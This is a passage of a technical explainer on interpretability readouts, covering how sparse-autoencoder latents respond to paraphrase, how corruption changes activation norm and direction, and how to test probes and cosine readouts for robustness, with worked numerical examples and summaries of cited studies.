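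Sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider. In the Gemma Scope collection, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in a second collection, which covers seven types of SAE on two models. One possible reason is absorption, in which a specialised latent such as "algebra" fires in place of a general one such as "maths". A wider SAE has room for more specialised latents.

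Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages latents that were too rare to yield 15 examples, and latents that failed to fire on more than 10% of their own examples after the passages were shortened. The second rule removed 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Some of the removed latents may need a longer context, but others are probably unreliable, so the true decline with width could be steeper. The trend was the same with other cutoffs and after correcting for how often latents fire.

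### Paraphrases and the number of active latents

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, changing both the words and the sentence structure. Sensitivity here is the probability that a latent active on the original text is still active on the paraphrase.

Common latents, which are active on at least half of the tokens, almost always survived rewording, but rare latents, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, did not. As the SAE grew from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128, their sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k to find out whether width or k caused the drop.

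| Active latents, k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with nearly tied scores at the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Averaged over k, sensitivity stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 at all three widths, so k caused the decline. Because a larger k also improved reconstruction, a researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have chosen one with less reliable rare latents.

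A larger k makes latents fire more often on average, so the group that counts as rare contains different kinds of latents at different values of k. Some of the decline may come from this change.

### The margin above the cutoff

Huang and colleagues explain the losses using each latent's margin, which is its score minus the score it needs to be active. A latent drops out when rewording makes its margin negative. In the toy SAE, the third latent's margin on A is 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, and the 11-degree rotation lowered it to −0.06.

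In the TopK SAE, 94.1% of the latents with the smallest margins dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those with the largest. The first figure probably overstates how many active latents were lost. It comes from 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so Huang and colleagues seem to have counted every latent that TopK selected. TopK sometimes selects latents with negative scores, which ReLU then sets to zero, so those latents were never active.

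A check on a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope avoids this problem, because every latent above its threshold is active. After a paraphrase, 61.8% of the tenth of active latents closest to their thresholds became inactive, compared with 1.5% of the tenth farthest above. This also fits Li and colleagues' finding that synonyms never switched off the most active latents.

The 61.8% is higher than random shifts alone would produce. If paraphrasing raised and lowered margins equally often, even a latent exactly at its threshold would drop out only half the time. But the average margin in that group fell from 0.10 to −0.34. Part of the fall is probably a selection effect. A latent counts only if it is active on the original, and some latents near the threshold are active only because of the original's particular wording. Selecting latents that are active on the paraphrases and testing them on the originals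 would probably show a similar fall.

### Do more active latents help or hurt?

Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that at a given width, their SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity. The two studies can both be right, because lowering the cutoff keeps some latents active on both of two similar texts but also admits weaker latents that are active on only one. Suppose a latent scores 5 on one text and 3 on a similar one. With a cutoff of 4, it drops out on the second text, and with a cutoff of 2, it stays active on both. But the lower cutoff also admits another latent that scores 2.2 on the first text and 1.8 on the second, so it drops out on the second.

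Tian and colleagues mainly chose passages on which a latent fires most strongly, so their results mostly reflect the first effect. Huang and colleagues also counted weakly active latents, so the second effect matters more in their results. If this is correct, a larger k makes a given strongly active latent more reliable but also adds many unreliable latents.

They also disagree about width, though they tested very different ranges, with at most 12,288 latents in the GPT-2 experiments and at least 65,000 in the Gemma Scope ones. When Huang and colleagues kept k at 64 on Gemma-2-9B and increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the sensitivity of rare latents fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, the same direction that Tian and colleagues found.

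### How far do the paraphrase results generalise?

Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the activations of single tokens but tested them on averages over whole texts. In a 20-token text, if one token's activation has a projection of 10 onto a latent's direction and the other 19 have projections of 0, the average has a projection of only 0.5. Averaging can push rare latents close to the cutoff and make them look more fragile than they are on individual tokens.

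The averages of different texts also seem to resemble one another. In a separate measurement, rare latents (those that fire on at most 5% of tokens) that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase 69% of the time. But they were also active on the paraphrase of an unrelated text 45% of the time, which is surprisingly high for such rare latents. So a sensitivity of 0.585 may reflect the meaning of the text less than it appears to.

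Longer training also made the larger SAE's rare latents less sensitive. Their sensitivity was 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens, 0.748 after a million and 0.585 after 10 million. This decline is about three times as large as the difference between the small and the large SAE. Naihin and Stambler trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, and nobody knows whether sensitivity would keep falling with that much training.

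Huang and colleagues propose the share of texts with nearly tied scores as a warning sign, but it doesn't transfer between models either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% of texts have nearly tied scores, versus 54% in GPT-2, yet rare latents in Qwen have a sensitivity of 0.929. Huang and colleagues compare the share only within a model, because each SAE has its own scale of scores.

### Training latents to keep their rank

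To make latents more stable, Huang and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss. For each latent that is active on the original text, the term compares its score on the paraphrase with a smooth average of the scores of the eight latents just below the paraphrase's cutoff. If the latent doesn't beat that average by at least 0.01, the term adds the shortfall, multiplied by a small weight, to the loss. For example, a latent that scores 0.30 against an average of 0.35 falls 0.06 short of the required 0.36.

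The table compares this repair with some alternatives, as averages over five training runs.

| Addition to the training loss | Sensitivity of rare latents | Reconstruction error | Latents that are ever active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Reward the same active latents on both texts | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment of the two texts | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
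| Widen the gap at the cutoff for all texts | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Keep active latents above their competitors | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap halved the number of near-ties but ruined the reconstruction and made rare latents less stable. The ranking repair left the number of near-ties almost unchanged and affected only which latents ranked higher in them.

The gain of 12.3 percentage points is somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues chose the best of 16 settings on the same 148 pairs of texts they used to measure it. On 1,712 new pairs, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 points. The baseline was also 12 points lower on the new pairs, even though the SAEs were the same, so sensitivities measured on different collections of text aren't comparable.

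The repair did little for other models. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 points in Qwen, where there was little to improve, and lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

Even in GPT-2, the repair may mostly make latents fire more often. In the comparison with unrelated texts, it raised activity from 69.0% to 75.5% on true paraphrases and from 45.2% to 50.7% on the unrelated texts. The gap, which measures how specific the latents are to a text's meaning, grew by only one percentage point. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired latents are more useful for interpretation.

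### Latents chosen over many texts

Rewording may mostly affect latents that respond to the form of the text rather than its meaning. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the latents that fail to recur when researchers retrain an SAE tend to have descriptions that mention capital letters, punctuation or parts of words. A paraphrase can easily change all of these. Descriptions of the latents that do recur are more often about how words function in context.

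Selecting latents for their behaviour over many texts also makes the choice more robust to rewording. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looks for latents that track five personality traits, using 500 pairs of contrasting texts for each trait. A latent qualifies if it is active on at least 80 more texts on one side of the contrast than on the other and passes a test of how often it fires. The latent chosen for each trait still qualified after a language model paraphrased all the texts.

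This test measures a latent's average behaviour, so a latent can pass even if rewording changes whether it is active on many individual texts. The latent for conscientiousness was active on 349 of the paraphrased texts in one group and 20 in the other, so it separates them well. The latent for openness also passed, but with 208 against 113, so it is a poor indicator of which group any single text belongs to.

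## Does ignoring magnitude protect a readout against corrupted inputs?

Ignoring magnitude protects a readout only in part. Corruption can change an activation vector's norm, its direction, or both. Changes in norm do not affect a readout that uses only the cosine, but changes in direction can. Such a readout can also fail in some cases where an ordinary probe does not.

### Splitting the change into norm and direction

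A probe measures a vector's projection onto the feature direction, which is the vector's norm times its cosine with that direction. The table shows A = (3, 4) after four corruptions. The probe is the malicious-request detector with weights u = (0.8, 0.6) and offset −3. The cosine readout classifies a vector as malicious if its cosine is above 0.85, a threshold that separates A from the harmless vector B, whose cosine is 0.80.

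| Effect on A | Vector | Norm | Cosine with u | Probe score | Probe | Cosine readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.96 | 1.8 | malicious | malicious |
| Shrinks | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.96 | −0.6 | harmless | malicious |
| Turns | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.28 | −1.6 | harmless | harmless |
| Shrinks and turns | (3.2, 0.6) | 3.26 | 0.90 | −0.08 | harmless | malicious |
| Gains a perpendicular part | (6, 0) | 6 | 0.80 | 1.8 | malicious | harmless |

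Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so it keeps the readout from flipping when corruption shrinks the activation vector, even if the vector also changes direction slightly. It doesn't help when the vector changes direction substantially.

In the last row, the cosine readout makes an error that the probe avoids. The corruption adds (3, −4), which is perpendicular to u, so it lowers the cosine without changing the projection. A massive activation can have this effect, and random noise in a layer with thousands of dimensions can have a similar one.

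When norm and cosine both change, a symmetric formula divides the change in the projection between them:

change in projection = (average cosine × change in norm) + (average norm × change in cosine),

where each average is over the clean and the corrupted value. For the vector that shrinks and turns, the two terms are −1.62 and −0.26. The loss of norm therefore accounts for 86% of the fall in the projection.

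### Do activations shrink on corrupted images?

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated or added noise to the inputs of two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. They multiplied each layer's activations by the next weight matrix and divided the average squared norm of the result by its value on ordinary images. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the corruption grew, and it fell further with depth.

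Their explanation starts with a change in the representation's direction. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to only some directions, and the representations of familiar images lie mostly along these. Representations of corrupted images lie less along them, so the matrix's output is smaller.

Suppose a weight matrix keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the second to zero. It maps (5, 0) to itself. If corruption rotates (5, 0) to (3, 4), which has the same norm, the matrix returns (3, 0). The output has lost 40% of its norm but kept its direction. A cosine readout after the matrix would be unaffected, while one before it would be computed on a vector rotated by 53 degrees. The same corruption can therefore change the direction of activations at one layer but only their norm at another.

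As the input's contribution shrinks, the network's biases make up more of the output, which approaches a constant. Kang and colleagues found that this constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. In classification, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. The trend held across eight datasets, including one of text. It did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors.

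Other work on unfamiliar images is less consistent. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses a low norm to detect images unlike the training data, but first has to find the block of layers where the difference is largest. By contrast, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that images from NINCO tend to have larger norms than images from the ImageNet dataset. NINCO is a collection of natural photographs whose subjects belong to none of the ImageNet classes.

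These results may be compatible, because a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object differs from a degraded photograph of a familiar one. But they show that unfamiliar input does not always reduce the norm.

### When lower contrast is pure scaling

In one idealised case, corruption changes only the input's norm. Halving an image's contrast moves every pixel halfway towards grey, which multiplies the input x by 0.5 if the network represents that grey as zero.

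Kang and colleagues write a ReLU network without biases as

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) …),

where the W's are weight matrices and σ is ReLU. ReLU preserves positive factors, which is also what makes the rescaling symmetry possible, so each layer passes the factor of 0.5 on to the next. Convolutions, pooling and skip connections without offsets also preserve the factor.

In such a network, changing an image's contrast doesn't affect a cosine readout unless the contrast drops to zero. The malicious-request probe has its own offset, so if A came from an image, the probe's classification would flip once the contrast fell below 62.5% of its original value.

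This argument fails when the units have biases, because biases don't shrink with the image. Suppose A's two entries come from ReLU units with weighted inputs of 4 and 2 and biases of −1 and 2.

| Contrast | Weighted inputs | Activations after bias and ReLU | Cosine with u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | (4, 2) | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| 50% | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.82 |
| 25% | (1, 0.5) | (0, 2.5) | 0.60 |
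| 0% | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.60 |

Halving the contrast now changes the activation vector's direction enough to flip the cosine readout. At zero contrast, the activations depend only on the biases, so every image gives the same cosine.

Other fixed offsets have the same effect. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned offset. Reducing contrast around the image's own average brightness both scales the input and adds a constant to it, unless the network represents that brightness as zero. The result for bias-free networks is therefore a limiting case, and a real classifier's response to contrast has to be measured.

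### What does "83% angle" measure?

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) attributes 83% of a shift caused by noise and blur to angle and 17% to norm balance. The angle and norms are not those of the activation vector, so this result is not direct evidence that corruption mostly changes the activation's direction.

Shu studied a ResNet-18 that classifies breeds of cats and dogs. A linear layer computes each class score from 512 channels, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. Shu made four small edits to the background of each image and recorded how much each edit changed the score of the class originally predicted. Adding up the changes separately for the positive-weight and negative-weight channels gives two lists of four numbers, P and N. The quantity that Shu split is the interference ratio

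R = ‖P + N‖² / (‖P‖² + ‖N‖²) = 1 + b·c.

Here c is the cosine between P and N, and b measures how similar their norms are, with b = 1 when they are equal. If R is below 1, the two groups of channels partly cancel each other's responses to the background.

For example, P = (2, 0, 0, 0) and N = (−1, 0, 0, 0) have c = −1 and b = 0.8, so R = 0.2. Halving both lists leaves b, c and R unchanged, so the ratio can't detect a uniform loss of norm, which is the change a cosine readout would protect against.

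Shu repeated the measurement on 444 images with strong Gaussian noise or blur.

| | Clean | Strongest noise | Strongest blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification accuracy | 87.6% | 34.7% | 25.9% |
| Background interference ratio R | 0.906 | 0.593 | 0.619 |
| Combined background response | 0.00351 | 0.00150 | 0.00559 |

R fell by 0.300 on average across noise and blur. Shu split this fall between b and c by applying the symmetric formula to the product b·c for each image. The change in c, whose average went from −0.140 to −0.452, accounted for 0.250 of the fall, and the change in b, from 0.676 to 0.829, accounted for the other 0.050. A separate set of 128 images gave a similar split, with about 85% from c and 15% from b.

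R fell by similar amounts under noise and blur, but the combined response, a squared measure of how much the background edits move the class score, fell by more than half under noise and rose by more than half under blur. Stronger cancellation therefore doesn't mean that the classifier became less sensitive to the background.

Shu also divided the change into its two parts only after seeing the results. Shu had expected corruption to weaken the cancellation but found the opposite in both sets of images. The pattern is more credible because it appeared in the second set, but the evidence still comes from one network. Measuring how much corruption rotates this network's activations would require applying the formula to the norm and cosine of the activation vectors themselves.

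### Robust features become rarer with depth

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured changes in activations more directly. They ran clean and corrupted images through a trained ResNet-18 and divided the change in each channel's feature map by the change in the image. They called a feature robust if this ratio was below a chosen threshold. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust features fell from early to later layers at every threshold they used.

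This fits the neuron-labelling results, in which noise changed more labels in deeper blocks. It is also a problem for interpretability, because researchers usually look for objects and other high-level concepts in the deeper layers.

However, the measure doesn't separate changes in norm from changes in direction, because shrinking a feature map can move it as far as rotating it. Yang and colleagues also describe their norm as normalised, but if they normalise only for the number of entries, a layer with larger activations would seem less robust. The ReLU rescaling symmetry could then make a channel look ten times less robust without changing what the network computes.

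Another of their experiments is less exposed to this problem. They ranked the channels in the network's first stage by robustness, kept either the more robust or the less robust half, and set the rest to zero. They then fitted a new linear classifier on clean images and compared its accuracy on clean and corrupted ones. Accuracy fell less with the more robust half across 15 types of corruption. Choosing which channels to read can therefore improve robustness without discarding the norm.

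### A readout that discards exact amplitudes

*RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) compares two readouts of the same network on corrupted handwritten digits. The network is a reservoir, a set of 1,024 randomly connected units whose connections are not trained. Each digit drives the reservoir for 60 steps, and a readout classifies the digit from the units' average activity. Both readouts use the same reservoir, so any difference in accuracy comes from the readout.

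The first readout is ridge regression, a linear method that uses the exact activity of every unit. The second, RECAP, sorts each unit's activity into one of eight equal bins between −1 and 1 and records which pairs of units share a bin. It then picks the class whose stored template has the most pairs in common with the digit. Zhang trained both on clean digits only.

The table gives the rise in error on corrupted digits as a percentage of the rise for AlexNet, an older image classifier, so lower is better.

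| Corruption | Ridge regression | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 99 | 52 |
| Contrast | 77 | 46 |
| Gaussian noise | 44 | 10 |
| Fog | 93 | 70 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 72 |
| Glass blur | 60 | 56 |
| Average of all 15 types | 55.0 | 34.1 |

RECAP does much better on brightness and contrast, as we would expect if discarding amplitude helps against changes in scale. It gains little on blur, which alters the shapes in an image. But the large gain on noise suggests that something else also helps. Bins absorb small changes in any direction, and a template can still match when many pairs are lost.

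RECAP has a higher clean error rate than ridge regression, 11.7% against 6.3%. The measure in the table subtracts clean error, so it doesn't reflect this difference. On glass blur, RECAP's advantage is 4% of AlexNet's rise in error. That advantage would offset RECAP's extra 5.4 percentage points of clean error only if AlexNet's error rose by 135 points, which is impossible, so RECAP must misclassify more glass-blurred digits than ridge regression does. Under contrast corruption, RECAP misclassifies fewer digits than ridge regression if AlexNet's error rises by more than about 17 points.

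The result applies only partly to interpretability. RECAP isn't strictly scale-invariant, because its bins are fixed. Activities of 0.3 and 0.6 fall into different bins, but after scaling by 0.4 they become 0.12 and 0.24 and fall into the same bin. RECAP also differs from ridge regression in its use of pairs, its templates and its learning rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of amplitude. Ridge regression on activity vectors scaled to norm 1 would be a cleaner test.

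The setting also differs from interpretability. Both readouts classify inputs as one of ten digits, whereas an interpretability readout has to identify what a trained network represents. A reservoir has no learned features to recover. Zhang tested only this dataset and left the effect of different random reservoirs to later work.

### The norm as a warning signal

A collapsed norm can mean that the input only weakly activates the features the network has learned. If A shrinks to (0.03, 0.04), its cosine with u is still 0.96, so a cosine readout still labels the input "malicious" with the same score. The score is also now more sensitive to small perturbations. Adding (0.05, −0.05) to the original A leaves the cosine at 0.96, but adding it to the shrunken vector lowers the cosine to 0.72.

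A classifier that doesn't normalize its activations becomes less confident as they shrink. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that larger norms are associated with larger class scores and higher probabilities.

Keeping the norm helps only if the readout defaults to a sensible answer when the norm collapses. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer about an image. The reward was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the network's constant prediction favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the noise increased, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

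The malicious-request probe's negative offset makes it classify very short vectors as harmless, which is the wrong default for a safety monitor. A cosine readout avoids this default but doesn't show whether a vector is too short to trust. Reporting the norm alongside the cosine would show this.

The norm can also mislead a detector of unfamiliar inputs. *Mahalanobis++* studies detectors that measure how far an activation vector lies from the training data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. In its experiment, halving the norms of unfamiliar images' vectors made the detector classify all of them as familiar, as did shrinking the vectors to zero. Scaling all vectors to the same norm before measuring distance improved detection. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* also found that this scaling helped detect images very different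 from the training data, and it notes that a perfect picture of a cat could look unfamiliar merely because its vector has an unusually high norm.

An unusual activation direction can reveal an unfamiliar input even if the readout ignores the activation's norm. A typical norm is weak evidence that a reading is reliable, because adversarial images can produce strong activations, and typing errors rotate a language model's activations while barely changing their norm.

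## How should a readout be tested for both kinds of robustness?

Scaling and corruption need separate tests because scaling stored activations affects only the readout, while corrupting an input also changes what the network computes. A corruption test therefore needs controls to show whether a changed reading comes from the readout or from the network's computation.

### Sweeping the scale

The researcher runs the network once on labeled inputs, stores the activations and freezes the readout, including all its weights, offsets, thresholds, stored means and normalization constants. For each value of α in a chosen range, the researcher then multiplies all the stored activations by α and records the readout's output.

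The range of α should reflect the norms that occur in practice. If nearly all tokens have norms between half and twice the median, a verdict that flips only at α = 16 hardly matters. Powers of two are convenient because multiplying by them normally causes no rounding.

The table shows a sweep for the malicious-request probe, where A is malicious and B is harmless.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Classified as malicious | AUC | Classified as malicious, offset removed |
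| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | −1.8 | −2.3 | neither | 1 | both |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | neither | 1 | both |
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.2 | A | 1 | both |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2.6 | both | 1 | both |
| 4 | 16.2 | 8.2 | both | 1 | both |

Removing the offset makes the verdicts constant, so the offset caused the flips. But the probe without an offset also classifies B as malicious at every scale. Removing an offset can identify the cause of flips but may leave a useless detector. A test should therefore compare the verdicts of each reduced readout with that same readout's verdicts at α = 1.

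For an SAE, the parts to remove in turn are the encoder offset, the centring offset and any activation threshold. Another check is to multiply all of these by α along with the activations, which should restore the original verdicts. If it doesn't, the readout contains some other fixed number, such as a cut-off on a probability.

Testing unit labels requires two runs at each α, one with the original response threshold and one with a threshold recomputed from the scaled activations. The first run shows how scaling affects a deployed labelling rule, and the second shows what a researcher would find by repeating the whole procedure.

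The per-input test gives each input its own random α and repeats this for several draws. Random factors can make a readout look more robust than it is, because their effects partly average out. A harsher version shrinks the activations only for inputs that have the property, as in the example where only the responses to buses were halved.

### Scaling inside the running network

Putting the scaled vector back into the network tests whether the model uses the norm. If a researcher scales the stream at layer 10 and reads it at layer 20, the result depends on the ten layers in between as well as the readout, so even a cosine readout can change.

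This experiment should therefore record the model's output probabilities alongside the reading. A run with α = 1 should reproduce the ordinary output, which confirms that the code for replacing activations doesn't itself change the output.

### Changing the weights but not the function

A third kind of test changes a network's weights without changing its function. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, applied it to neural fields, which are small networks that each store one image and return its value at a given coordinate. Most of the classifiers they tested were weight readers, which predict what the image shows from the field's weights rather than its activations.

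Reordering a ReLU field's hidden neurons leaves its output unchanged, as does applying the ReLU rescaling symmetry. Cha and colleagues chose rescaling factors from 1/16 to 16. They compared the outputs of the original and altered fields and found differences of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The table gives accuracy on 120 test fields that store six kinds of shape, so chance is 16.7%.

| What the reader receives | Original | Reordered | Rescaled | Both |
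| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 summary statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 96.7% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| The same statistics after normalisation | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| A sorted list of the normalised weights | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| The field's output at 81 points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy falls from 96.7% to 24.2% when input corruption and activation rescaling are combined, and testing each separately shows that rescaling causes the drop. Normalisation cancels the rescaling by dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their joint length and multiplying its outgoing weight by that length.

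The last three readers are equally invariant, but their accuracy ranges from 71.7% to 100%, so a robustness test must report accuracy as well as stability. The sorted list may do worse because a small difference between two images can change the order and move a neuron's weights to another place in the list.

Cha and colleagues also warn against normalising only at test time, because the reader then receives inputs unlike those it trained on. The same applies to probes, so a researcher has to train a new probe on normalised activations to find out whether normalisation helps.

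For activation readouts, this audit suits procedures that should work on any network, such as neuron labelling. It is less informative for a frozen probe, because its weights fit one particular scaling of the units.

### Making the corrupted inputs

Every corrupted input should have a clean counterpart, so that the researcher can compare readings of the same image or text. The strength of the corruption should also be adjustable. For typing errors, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adjusts the probability that each eligible token is selected for corruption. Each selected token has one letter either doubled or replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard.

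It matters which part of a prompt the errors affect. On maths and multiple-choice questions, the same paper corrupts only the wording of the problem and leaves the system prompt and answer-format markers unchanged. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) corrupts the entire prompt, including the instructions and answer choices, so a model could solve a problem correctly but lose the point because it misread how to format the answer.

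A readout should be tested on more than one random set of errors. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a misspelt question was correct. They compared the probe's AUC with that of the model's own confidence, and repeated the experiment with four random sets of errors.

On GSM8K maths problems, the main run showed a gain of 0.090. The four draws showed an average gain of 0.073 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.195), but one showed a loss of 0.037. On ARC-Challenge science questions, all four draws showed a gain, averaging 0.078.

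Resampling the test questions would not have revealed this variation, because it leaves the errors in each question unchanged. The loss on GSM8K came from choosing different probe settings on that draw, not from unusually harsh errors. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, for each draw of errors.

Swapping two characters can change the numbers in a maths problem, which may make the original answer wrong. Only 46% of the corrupted GSM8K prompts kept every number intact, and a language model used as a judge rated the problem as unchanged in just 28%. Agreement between the two checks was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (1 is perfect agreement).

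The probe's gain was positive on both subsets (0.182 and 0.149), so altered numbers don't explain it. Still, neither check is reliable enough to use alone. It would be safer to protect the words or numbers that determine the correct answer, and have people check a sample of the rest.

Yadav and colleagues also replaced words with real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which left all the numbers in the problems intact. The probe's gain was again 0.148, but the model solved 76.5% of the misspelt problems, versus 56.0% of the clean ones in the main experiment. Misspellings are unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the two experiments probably differed in some other setting. Every corruption test should therefore include a clean run under the same settings.

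### How large is a large change?

A rotation of 5 degrees or a loss of 30% of active latents means little without two reference points. The lower one is the change from repeating the measurement on clean data. The upper one is the difference between unrelated inputs. The corruption's effect can then be expressed as

(change from corruption − change from rerun) / (change for unrelated inputs − change from rerun),

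where 0 means no more than ordinary variation and 1 means as much as a different input.

In Llama, one typo ten tokens before the closing marker rotated the activation at that marker by 4.7 degrees, and an unrelated prompt rotated it by 34.6 degrees. If rerunning the same prompt changes almost nothing, the typo's effect relative to the unrelated prompt is 4.7/34.6 = 0.14. In GPT-2, 69% of the rare latents stayed active on a paraphrase and 45% on an unrelated text. If all of them stay active on a rerun, the relative effect of paraphrasing is (100 − 69)/(100 − 45) = 0.56, which means paraphrasing caused more than half the drop that an unrelated text did.

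Resampling the clean inputs gives the rerun baseline for labels. If a language model writes the labels, they may vary even when the inputs are identical, so both the clean and the altered input need repeated runs, as Cha and colleagues show.

Suppose a labelling model calls a unit "bus" or "van" with equal probability on clean data, but always "bus" on noisy data. A clean label and a noisy label disagree 50% of the time. Two clean labels also disagree 50% of the time, so subtracting the clean baseline gives zero and misses the change. Two noisy labels never disagree, so the average of the clean and noisy baselines is 25%. Subtracting this average instead leaves 25%, which detects the change.

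### Adding noise of a known size

Artificial noise in the activations provides another comparison. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, add Gaussian noise to produce a chosen correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the entries of the clean and noisy vectors. For an activation vector h and a target distance c, the noise needs a variance of about

σ² = Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1),

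where Var(h) is the variance of h's entries. For c = 0.2, the noise's standard deviation is 0.75 times that of the entries, and for c = 0.5 it is 1.73 times. Onoo and colleagues use ten levels from 0.1 to 0.99.

A researcher can measure how far a real corruption, such as a typo, moves the activations, and then add random noise that moves them the same distance. In David and colleagues' experiments, the cosine between clean and misspelt tokens was 0.56 to 0.73, which is a correlation distance of about 0.27 to 0.44 if the vectors' entries average close to zero. If typos flip more verdicts than noise at the same distance, they must move the activations in directions to which the readout is especially sensitive.

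A fair comparison between the noise and typos requires two adjustments to the noise, one of which is to rescale each noisy vector to its original norm. Without rescaling, the noise lengthens the vector by a factor of about 1/(1 − c), so the norm doubles at c = 0.5, whereas typos barely change it.

Massive activations also inflate the variance. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a single entry of 1,000 raises the variance to about 245 if the others have a variance of 1. Even c = 0.1 then requires noise with a standard deviation of 7.6, which is much larger than the ordinary entries. The massive coordinates should be left out when setting the noise level.

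Onoo and colleagues used this noise to study how much information activations retain. They searched for an image whose activations matched the noisy ones, and counted the original as recovered if the two images were close enough. In VGG19, recovery tolerated an average distance of 0.81 in the first layer but only 0.11 at the start of the fifth block. So, at least in early layers, information can survive noise that would disrupt a simpler readout.

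### Did the readout fail or did the model change?

A second readout, or a refit on corrupted data, is more informative if we also compare the model's behaviour on clean and corrupted inputs. The table applies when the frozen readout has failed on corrupted inputs.

| Model's behaviour | Second or refitted readout | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Works | The frozen readout failed |
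| Unchanged | Fails | The information may be in another layer or form |
| Changed | Works | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Changed | Fails | The model has probably lost the information |

Comparing behaviour requires its own rerun baseline. Khatri found that changing the batch size at low precision flipped 0.14% of probe verdicts but 2.1% of the model's next-token choices. Token choices flip more often because the two most likely tokens are often nearly tied, so a changed word in the output is weak evidence that the model understood the input differently.

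Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and reveals its tokens over many steps. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* tests two diffusion models and two left-to-right models under 32 combinations of noise type and strength. The noise changed the behaviour of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.5% to an average of 43.4%.

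Yadav and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish corrupted tokens from clean ones. At the best layer, the probes were more than 93% accurate in all four models. The researchers argue that the models register the corruption when reading the prompt, so the failure must come later, when they generate the answer.

High probe accuracy in detecting corrupted words doesn't establish that the model recovered their meaning. If a name becomes unreadable, a probe can easily detect the unusual token even though the model can no longer identify the name. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and only consistent with a failure during generation.

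The paper also reports that masking suspicious tokens and letting the model fill them in didn't reliably help, and cites this as further support. But the repairs were poor. For example, the spell-checker in one version flagged valid mathematical variables. A perfect repair would restore the clean prompt and the original accuracy, so these failures don't show where the problem is.

*Unsure but Certain* provides direct evidence that corruption probes and correctness probes measure different things. On LLaDA, a corruption probe separated clean from corrupted inputs with an AUC of 0.986, but predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.548. A probe trained on correctness predicted it with an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for the model's own confidence. A second readout must therefore target the same property as the first.

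**Frozen and refitted probes.** Yadav and colleagues also tested how far one frozen probe transfers by fitting it on clean GSM8K prompts and prompts with swapped characters, then applying it to other errors and to ARC-Challenge. The table gives its gain in AUC over the model's confidence.

| Test data | Gain with the frozen probe |
| --- | --- |
| GSM8K, swapped characters | 0.145 |
| GSM8K, neighbouring-key errors | 0.126 |
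| GSM8K, inserted characters | 0.108 |
| GSM8K, deleted words | 0.035 |
| ARC-Challenge, swapped characters | 0.021 |

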